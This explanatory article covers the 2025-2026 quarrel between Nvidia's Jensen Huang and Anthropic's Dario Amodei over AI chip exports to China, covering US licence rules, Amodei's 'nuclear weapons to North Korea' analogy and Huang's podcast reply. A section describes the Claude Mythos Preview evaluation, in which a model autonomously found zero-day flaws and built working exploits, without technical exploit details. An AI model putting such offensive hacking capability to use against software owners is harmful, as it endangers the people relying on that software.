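# Jensen Huang's rejection of Dario Amodei's comparison of AI chip sales to selling nuclear weapons

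## AI chips, American export rules and the two companies before 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, said that selling advanced AI chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That April Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, called such comparisons "lunacy" on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The two men were arguing about export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Since 2022 American officials have used these rules to decide which AI chips Chinese customers may buy, and have changed those limits several times.

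Nvidia designs the processors that much of the AI industry depends on. Huang co-founded it in 1993 and was still running it when he and Amodei fell out in 2025. In December 2025 the German broadcaster DW described Nvidia as the largest US company by market value. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 with safety as a core mission (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) put the company's revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, up from $1 billion. The two companies also do business with each other, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic.

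### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by the model's numbers, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Training a model means doing the same arithmetic on enormous quantities of text and adjusting the model's numbers so that its predictions improve. An AI chip can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed for drawing images on screens.

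Training the largest AI models takes many thousands of chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US government proposed controls in January 2025 on certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the later dispute, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At full speed, a single H200 would need about 3,200 years to do 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of them would need twelve days, and in practice a good deal longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Running a finished model takes far less computation per answer, but a popular service has to answer millions of people at once, which also takes data centres full of chips.

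AI developers call the total processing power available for all this compute. More compute tends to produce better models, a pattern known as a scaling law. Amodei illustrates it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* with invented round figures: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability, and Amodei guessed in January 2025 that it fell by a factor of about four a year. He argues that this does not reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the whole saving on training smarter models.

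Three more terms recur in the dispute. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. The industry names nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process, which generally packs more circuitry into the same area and uses less power. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Amodei's company, Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that Chinese factories struggle to make chips at 7 nanometres or below in large numbers because they cannot legally buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is memory that manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor. It often limits a chip's real speed, because the processor sits idle when data arrives more slowly than it can calculate. The H200 has more HBM than its predecessor,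 the H100, and so processes data faster, according to *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025). CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Developers have written years of code for it, and moving that code to a rival's hardware takes time and money.

Nvidia releases its chips in generations. The H100 and H200 belong to Hopper. Blackwell came next, and Vera Rubin follows Blackwell.

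### From October 2022 to the H200 decision

American controls first targeted individual companies. The first Trump administration put Chinese firms such as the telecoms and chip company Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to supply. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said the new rule would restrict China's ability to "obtain advanced computing chips", as *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023) reports. The administration was worried about military use of the chips. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government seeks to turn commercial advances to military use, and AI chips are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses.

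The 2022 rule kept the H100 out of China but not the H800, a Hopper chip that Nvidia adapted to fall below the limits. A year later the bureau conceded that the rule had left China able to buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best, according to the think tank CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In its October 2023 update, the bureau judged chips by their total processing performance and their performance density, roughly the performance per unit of chip area, which ended legal sales of the H800. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which Amodei described as less efficient for training but more efficient for running a finished model. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

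On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for connecting to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) told investors in a securities filing that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and it warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The eventual charge was $4.5 billion. According to the results Nvidia (2025) published in May, H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April were $4.6 billion, about a tenth of the company's total revenue of $44.1 billion.

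In August the administration reversed itself and approved exports of the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that this arrangement might conflict with the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with a statute that bars the bureau from collecting fees for export licences.

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced a much bigger concession on Truth Social, his social network. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that, after weeks of deliberation with advisers, Trump agreed to let Nvidia ship the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% surcharge. Sales would go to "approved customers", and Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "responded positively!" The deal excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips. But the H200 was a chip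 Nvidia sold to its American customers, whereas it had made the H20 weaker to satisfy the American rules.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law. Exporters still need a licence for every sale to China, but officials now judge qualifying applications case by case. Officials had previously reviewed them under a "presumption of denial", which meant they refused a licence unless the applicant could show that it should be granted.

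A chip qualifies if it stays under two limits. Its total processing performance, or TPP, must be less than 21,000, and data must move between the chip and its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP comes from an older technical note in the export regulations. The formula multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on, and the highest result across number formats counts. Nvidia's published specifications for the H200 give

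990 trillion operations a second × 16 bits ≈ 15,840.

The H200's score is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second. Both figures are about three-quarters of their limits, so a chip roughly a third faster would still be within both. But Nvidia might not be able to design a new chip for China up to those limits, because the bureau's summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

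The applicant must then make nine certifications, several of which protect American buyers. It has to show that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. The total processing power of a given chip model sent to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received of that model since its launch. If US customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive at most half a million.

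The chips also may not go to a military or military-intelligence user, or be used for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, because anyone can rent a chip over the internet, and the exporter must list the remote users it expects from China, Russia, North Korea and five other places. An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country. Much of this depends on what the Chinese buyer reports about itself. The exporter submits a description of the buyer's screening and physical security, and the laboratory confirms only that the chips are what the exporter says they are.

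Laboratory testing also gives the government a way to collect its 25%. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and shipments to China directly from abroad still face the presumption of denial, so an H200 bound for China has to enter the United States for testing. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of chips such as the H200, so the government's cut is formally a tax on imports rather than exports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) presents the tariff as a national security measure. The tariff exempts chips that support the American technology supply chain but presumably applies to chips passing through to China, as the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

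Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau statement, saying controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". It was unclear whether there would be many sales. Within days of the rule, Covington noted that Chinese officials had reportedly told several companies they would not approve H200 imports outside special cases such as university research.

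### The quarrel of 2025

Amodei had been making the case against such sales for a year. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong export controls in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched American ones at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied with the essay on DeepSeek, still the fullest statement of the reasoning behind the later comparison.

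Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and he expected it in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have what Amodei calls "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", and China, with its larger industrial base, might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not get them, the United States and its allies would lead for a time, and might keep the lead because AI systems can help to build better ones. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, which made them the most important factor in determining which outcome occurred. He said the aim was to prevent military dominance, and added that China should share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine.

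DeepSeek did little to weaken this argument. Amodei estimated that it had matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost on or above the normal downward trend. It reportedly owned 50,000 Hopper chips worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought that many chips could be smuggled, but that a hundred times more would be very hard to hide. He also wrote that the government should ban the H20, which it temporarily did three months later.

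Controls on American chips can work only if Chinese factories can't make enough good chips themselves. Amodei and Pottinger argued that Huawei's Ascend chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's best and that Huawei seemed unable to meet even Chinese demand. Huang took the opposite view of Huawei, and much of the later argument depends on which of them was right.

Nvidia and Anthropic first clashed in public over the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to sort countries into three tiers of access to AI chips, with China in the lowest. On 30 April 2025, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) urged the government to keep and tighten the rule. Countries in the middle tier could buy the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without permission. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because smugglers could place repeated orders just below it. It also warned that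 by 2027 countries with older chips could face training costs ten times higher than those with the newest, a claim it based on computing power doubling every two years. At that pace, a tenfold gap takes nearly seven years to develop, so the figure fits a buyer limited to chips from about 2020 better than one with the H800s and H20s that Chinese companies had already bought.

Anthropic's claim that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters caught the attention of the press. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* that an Nvidia spokesperson told reporters American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics". This reply addressed the anecdotes, but Anthropic had also cited cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. CSIS had earlier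 relayed a finding by another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained restricted chips through smuggling.

Nvidia's more serious points were about competition. The spokesperson said that China has half of the world's AI researchers and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Huang praised Huawei in Washington the same day and said that China was "not behind" in AI, according to Newsio's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling tall tales* (2025). He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the controls were pushing American chipmakers out of the world's largest market, that "our absence will not stop demand", and that Huawei was already building AI data centres in other countries. Anthropic answered that national security "is bigger than the interest of any single company". Both companies had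 money at stake, since Nvidia wanted the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would have used the chips. In May the Trump administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule.

The dispute turned personal in June, and for a while it had little to do with chips. At the VivaTech trade show in Paris, a reporter asked Huang about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI "so scary that only they should do it", with "they" meaning Anthropic. Safe development happens in the open, Huang argued, adding, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had asked for transparency rules that would also bind Anthropic.

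Amodei replied on 30 July, on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an emotional interview in which Amodei spoke of his father, who had died of an illness that became largely curable a few years later. Amodei called the idea that he thought nobody else could build AI safely, and so wanted to control the industry, "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard." That idea was a paraphrase of Huang, who had not spoken of controlling the industry, though he came close in Paris when he said Anthropic thought it "should be the only company building it". Nvidia responded by accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", meaning rules that would hobble developers who give their models away.

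Anthropic returned to the subject of chips through the autumn. In September Amodei told Axios that chips may be America's only advantage over China (*Chips may be "only advantage we have" over China, Amodei says*, 2025). On 2 December Chhabra gave the Senate subcommittee the company's most developed case, testifying that American AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that American designers' output was perhaps a hundred times as large. China had more electricity, more science graduates and far more factories, Chhabra said, and meaningfully lagged only in compute.

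Chhabra also answered Huang's argument about Huawei. Both men feared a world that runs on Chinese technology. Huang wanted to keep selling so that Huawei would not take the customers. Chhabra thought American chips would fill the gap in China's supply just long enough for Chinese firms to catch up and then push the Americans out, as Chhabra said had happened with 5G telephone networks. In the testimony, Chhabra specifically asked the government to refuse "H200-class chips". Chhabra thought relaxing the controls would be a serious mistake and compared it to the Clinton administration's decision to let China into the World Trade Organization.

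Trump approved exports of the H200 six days later. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. On 20 January, in Davos, Amodei made a stronger comparison, likening AI chip sales to selling nuclear weapons.

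## Amodei's comparison at Davos, January 2026

Amodei made the comparison on 20 January 2026, in an interview with Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei calls shipping the H200 "a big mistake" with "incredible national security implications", and adds, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

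That short version leaves out the end of the sentence, where Amodei imagined the seller "bragging, oh yeah, Boeing made the case". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says US 'Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea'* printed this wording, which is closer to what Amodei said aloud and includes an "I don't know" in the middle. Other outlets tidied it up. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s CEO stuns Davos with Nvidia criticism* has "[bragging that] Boeing made the casings", with the reporter's words in brackets.

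Amodei gave a longer version at the same meeting, on a panel called "The Day After AGI" with Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked Amodei about the administration's reasoning, which she understood to be that selling chips binds China into American supply chains. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that this might suit "telecom or something", where it could make sense to want the world's data centres to run on Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's. He thought selling AI chips was more like deciding to "sell nuclear weapons to North Korea because that produces some profit for Boeing", after which Americans could tell themselves that the US was winning.

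The third version appears in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay that Amodei published on his blog the following Monday, 26 January (Fortune, 2026). He argues against the idea that "spreading our tech stack around the world" helps America to win "in some general, unspecified economic battle". A tech stack is the set of chips, software and tools that developers use together to build and run AI. Amodei writes that selling chips for that reason is like arming North Korea and "then bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing".

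Amodei's mention of Boeing is his answer to a reply that supporters of the sales could make, which is that the chips carry some danger but bring America revenue, jobs, and Chinese developers who rely on American products. Without Boeing, the comparison would mean only that the goods are dangerous and the buyer is hostile. In his example, an American company makes the casings and gets paid, but the United States is still worse off because North Korea now has the missile. Market share is a sensible measure of success for most exports, but a bad one for exports that give the buyer power over the seller.

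The clause can't show that AI chips are that kind of export. Amodei has to establish that separately, and he gave his reasons across the interview, the panel and the essay.

### The argument behind the comparison

Put together, his reasons extend the case he had made a year earlier in the DeepSeek essay:

1. Within a few years, AI systems will amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".
2. A government that controls such a system when its rivals have none could overpower them, and could also repress its own people far more thoroughly.
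3. Building and running such a system takes enormous compute, and compute is what China lacks.
4. The United States is years ahead of China in making chips, and the systems will probably arrive before China catches up.
5. So selling AI chips to China transfers national power to the Chinese government in the years when it matters most.

The first two premises explain why Amodei chose nuclear weapons for his comparison. Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) recounts that he asked Micklethwait to imagine up to 100 million people, each smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, all under the control of one country. In the essay, he writes that a government could use them to coordinate swarms of armed drones, read and make sense of the world's electronic communications, write propaganda tailored to each citizen, and advise on strategy as a "virtual Bismarck".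 Amodei isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would work against such an opponent, which might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. As in the DeepSeek essay, he also expects a lead in AI to be self-reinforcing.

In support of the third premise, Amodei told Micklethwait that the heads of Chinese AI companies say the chip embargo is holding them back. Their word is decent evidence, since they know their own bottlenecks. But Hassabis had said at Davos the day before that Chinese companies were only about six months behind the leading Western laboratories, according to The Independent's *AI boss says chip sales to China ‘like selling nuclear weapons’*. Amodei's claim that America is "many years ahead" is about making chips, so it doesn't contradict Hassabis's estimate. Still, if China is years behind in chips and only months behind in models, the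 chip shortage has slowed its AI development less than one might expect.

Amodei responded that the Chinese models had never really caught up. He said their developers had tuned them to do well on published tests, and that Anthropic had almost never lost a deal to one. The sales record is weak evidence, because a Western business might avoid a Chinese supplier for reasons unrelated to quality.

The fourth premise depends on timing. On the panel, Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer, while Hassabis estimated five to ten years. Amodei concedes in a footnote to the essay that withholding chips can delay China by a few years at most, since "on longer timescales, they will build their own chips". If Hassabis is right, the lead in chips could be gone before such AI arrives.

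In a second footnote, Amodei writes that he would oppose the sales even if powerful AI were much further off. He thinks, as Chhabra did, that they only help China along while it builds its own chip industry, and he writes that nobody can get China "addicted" to American chips. This argument relies only on a prediction about how Chinese industry responds to American sales, not on a critical period.

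Amodei also wants the lead for a reason that has more to do with safety than with war. He told the panel that he preferred Hassabis's slower timeline and wished the world had five to ten years. Minton Beddoes replied, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said he couldn't because America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. Without American chips, he argued, China would fall behind and the race would become "a question of competition between me and Demis", which he was very confident the two of them could work out. In the essay, he calls the lead a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

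A buffer helps only if the companies use it that way. Amodei and Hassabis ran only some of the American AI laboratories, and the essay offers little on how to restrain the others beyond a common legal framework and industry standards. In it, Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic has proposed.

### What Amodei did not claim

Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI. The weapon in his comparison is the AI that a very large number of chips could train and run, not a single chip such as an H200, so his argument is about large quantities.

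He also did not say that China is like North Korea, which he used as an example of a country that everyone agrees should not be sold nuclear weapons. In the essay he writes that North Korea has no significant AI industry. He puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of worries because China combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies and AI companies, including by implication his own, are further down the list. He writes that he has no animus towards China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

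The Independent overstated Amodei's analogy when it wrote that he had compared Nvidia to "an international arms dealer". In all three versions of the analogy, Boeing is the supplier whose sales other people boast about, and the government decides whether to sell. When Micklethwait asked whether David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, was "basically arming the Chinese", Amodei declined to talk about particular people and criticised the policy instead. On the panel he said the analogy "should just make clear how I see this trade-off", so he was offering it as an illustration.

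### First responses

Nvidia seems not to have responded to the comparison that week, though some reports gave the impression that it had. IBTimes UK, for example, followed Amodei's remarks with a company statement that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". But Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo had given Axios that statement the week before Davos, for a story about a bill in Congress. Briefly's *MAGA targets Brian Mast over AI chips regulation* excerpts the Axios story.

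On 21 January, the day after Amodei's interview, Huang appeared on stage in Davos with Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock. Haider (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Calls Anthropic's Claude 'Incredible'*, reports that Huang said "Claude is incredible" and recommended Anthropic's product to anyone with a software company. Huang did not call comparisons like Amodei's "lunacy" until April.

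Sacks warned the same day that a "fit of pessimism" could cost America the AI race. The examples in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) are state AI laws and a proposed halt to building data centres, with no mention of chips. He had been blunter a week earlier, when he replied "Correct" to a social media post attacking the bill in Congress as a way to undermine Trump. According to *Washington Is Divided on AI Chip Exports*, the post also claimed that Amodei was among the people secretly behind the bill.

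Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced the bill, the AI Overwatch Act, in December after Trump approved the H200 sales. It would give his committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to review and potentially block each licence to export advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, Reuters reported. On 21 January his committee voted 42 to 2 to advance it, with one member voting present. By then the bill also included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

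The vote came after Amodei's remarks, but the bill was already moving and Mast was already comparing chips to weapons. The week before Davos, he had told a hearing that Congress should oversee chip sales as it oversees missile sales. At the vote he asked why members wouldn't want to know what "the AI arms dealers" planned to sell. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he calls Nvidia's chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and describes the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. Mast's claim is in one way stronger than Amodei's because it concerns current weapons and wars, while Amodei's depends on AI that nobody had yet built.

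Despite the lopsided vote, the bill was not certain to become law. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who had a large say in whether the full House would vote on it, had taken no position. Opponents argued, as Huang did, that the permitted chips were not the most advanced and that selling them kept Beijing dependent on American technology.

Mishra (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes* that by 28 January Amodei had repeated the comparison to the founders of Axios and urged Congress to cut off China's supply of chips.

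### The interview with Patel

Amodei gave his fullest defence of the controls on Dwarkesh Patel's long-form interview podcast, where Huang would later attack the comparison. SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* dates Amodei's interview to 13 February 2026.

Amodei told Patel that export controls fit the beliefs of almost everyone in Congress, in both parties. The vote in Mast's committee gives that claim some support. He also called the arguments against the controls "fishy" and said the sales were happening because "there's so much money riding on it". Those two remarks are about motive. Both Anthropic and Nvidia had money at stake, which doesn't make either company's argument wrong.

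Patel then asked the obvious question: why shouldn't America and China both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter?

Amodei's first worry was that attack might be much easier than defence. Either country could then destroy the other, as with nuclear weapons, but the situation would be more dangerous. His second worry was that, although nuclear deterrence is stable, nobody knows which side would win a fight between two AIs. If each government puts its own chances of winning at 90%, both are willing to fight, even though at least one is badly overestimating its chances. He also feared that even a peaceful balance could leave half the world under governments that use AI to make themselves almost impossible to remove.

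Patel objected that this was a "fully general argument" against letting AI spread anywhere. Amodei accepted that it would spread eventually, but he was concerned about who would be ahead when it mattered. He expects a moment, or a few of them, when AI gives one side a large military advantage, for example by letting that side see into every computer system in the world. Governments will then have to negotiate what he calls "the rules of the road", and he wants democracies to be in the stronger position. He said he was not proposing that they simply take charge.

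The point about uncertainty does not clearly favour an American lead. A lead removes doubt about who would win only if it is large and visible to both sides, and a government that sees itself falling hopelessly behind has a reason to act early. Amodei said something close to this when Patel raised a line in the essay suggesting that people could not accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Amodei said he had been exploring that view without endorsing it, and the essay does introduce it as "an even stronger version" of his position. He added that if democracies committed themselves to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments would act now in ways that could cause instability.

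Patel's best objection was historical. In the 1970s and 1980s, America chose to engage with China despite its government. Patel thinks that was right, because more than a billion people became much better off and isolation might not have made the country any freer. He gave North Korea as an example of what isolation can look like.

Amodei replied that a ban on chips need not cover everything. If AI produces cures for diseases, companies can sell the cures to authoritarian countries while withholding the chips and data centres. He was also happy to see data centres in Africa, as long as China didn't own them. Patel pointed out that this still meant giving up gains from trade for both Chinese and Americans. Amodei thought the loss was justified because he expected powerful AI to make growth easy, while political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth would be hard to secure. That answer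 relies on the same forecast as the rest of his case, because the lost trade matters little only if AI soon makes everyone rich.

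## What Huang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, 15 April 2026

Patel had Huang on the podcast two months after interviewing Amodei. They spent about 37 minutes on China, according to the transcript Patel published as *Jensen Huang*. Patel began by saying he didn't know whether selling chips to China was good, but liked to play devil's advocate against his guests. He had asked Amodei why America and China couldn't both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter, so he said he would put the opposite case to Huang. Much of what Patel then argued was therefore Amodei's position, and not necessarily his own.

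He opened with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose AI model that turned out to be extremely good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These were zero-days, meaning the software's developers didn't know about them and so hadn't fixed them.

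*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to work alone. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy of the model then judged whether the flaw was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. One run found a 27-year-old bug. It came from two small errors in how OpenBSD keeps track of missing data, and an attacker who combined them could crash the machine remotely.

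Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done this with Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one by the next morning. Nobody had trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which suggests that any laboratory that builds a good enough coding model will also get a hacking tool.

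The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Outside experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic couldn't publish details of the others. Later findings have supported the estimate. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing (2026).

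Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their systems before anyone else had a model as capable. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might have the advantage at first. Anthropic also wrote that the new capabilities were another reason for America and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

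Patel summarised most of this accurately, but he was wrong to say that Anthropic would hold the model for a month while companies repaired their software and then release it. Anthropic had announced no such date. Repairs were slow, and the company said in its May update that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with filters that send requests about hacking to a weaker model.

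Patel asked Huang whether it would threaten American companies and national security if Chinese companies and the Chinese government had the chips to train a model like Mythos and run millions of copies of it.

### "It's not good"

Huang replied that the compute Anthropic had used for Mythos was "abundantly available in China", a claim he defended for much of the interview. He wasn't alarmed by Mythos itself. Finding bugs is "what AI is supposed to do", he said, and he was delighted that AI had become good enough to do it. He expected thousands of AI agents to watch over each powerful one and keep it secure. He said building those defences would take a healthy open-source community, and pointed out that much of the world's open-source work comes from China.

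This is close to what Anthropic's own researchers expect in the long run. Patel worried about the period before that. He argued that American laboratories had reached this level first because they had more compute, which gave American companies time to prepare. He added that an attacker with a million AI hackers is much more dangerous than one with a thousand, and that the number depends on how many chips the attacker has.

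"We should always be first and we should always have more," Huang said. But he thought China had already passed the threshold that worried Patel, so withholding chips would not prevent anything. Huang himself feared that the world's AI models would come to run best on Huawei's chips.

Patel then asked Huang how it would be good if a Chinese company used Nvidia hardware to get to the next Mythos first and find all the security holes in American software.

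"It's not good," Huang said, and then said it again. "So let's not let it happen."

Huang wanted the world's AI built on what he called the American tech stack, but he struggled to say how that would keep a more capable China from launching the attacks. When Patel asked, he answered, "There's no guarantee either way." He was right that export controls offer no guarantee, but Patel had claimed only that they buy time to prepare. Huang did not say how selling the chips would help security in the meantime. Instead, he asked why Patel wanted one layer of the AI industry to lose a whole market so that another could benefit.

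### "Lunacy", "lousy" and "illogical"

By the time Amodei came up again, Huang was visibly impatient with the argument. He said the United States was ahead and should stay ahead. He added that Nvidia was an American company and asked why Patel's philosophy required giving up so much of the world's market.

Patel answered by paraphrasing Amodei, saying "Dario had this quote" and comparing the sales to Boeing bragging that "we're selling North Korea nukes" in casings made by Boeing. His paraphrase was slightly inaccurate, since in Amodei's versions other people do the bragging, but it kept the main point.

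"Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," Huang said.

Patel didn't ask Huang why before offering his own analogy. He said AI is like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses, but which America doesn't want to send to other countries. Huang started to ask who was sending enriched uranium, and Patel interrupted to explain that the uranium stood for compute. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and "an illogical analogy".

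Press reports merged the two replies. NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* quotes Amodei's words from Davos, then presents all three insults as a single response to them, without mentioning uranium. Only "lunacy" was about Amodei's comparison, and Huang said it in reply to Patel's paraphrase, without naming Amodei. He called Patel's uranium comparison "lousy" and "illogical".

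The headline is still fair in substance. Patel had just named Amodei, and "anything that you just mentioned" plainly covers nuclear weapons for North Korea. But Huang said little about Amodei's version at that point, and the merged quotation makes this hard to see. He called it lunacy without saying why, and gave his reasons only later, mostly in reply to Patel.

### Talking to China

Patel tried again without the analogies. If compute can run a model that breaks into any American software, "how is that not a weapon?"

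Huang didn't say whether it was one. He said the way to solve the problem was dialogue with Chinese researchers, with China and every other country, "to make sure that people don't use technology in that way." He had made the same appeal at the start of the conversation, when he said "victimizing" the Chinese and turning them into an enemy was probably not the best way to make the world safe. He said American and Chinese AI researchers needed to be talking, and the two countries should try to agree on what not to use AI for. He blamed the lack of such talks on "our current attitude about China as an adversary", although he had called China an adversary a few sentences earlier.

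The policy writers MacCarthy and Schonander drew the same lesson from Mythos. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published in May 2026, they argued that the security worries raised by the model gave the US and Chinese governments a reason to start talking about AI risks. But they did not see talks as a substitute for export controls. In July they advised leaving the controls off the agenda and keeping to shared technical dangers such as cyberattacks (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). They also wanted each delegation to include technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

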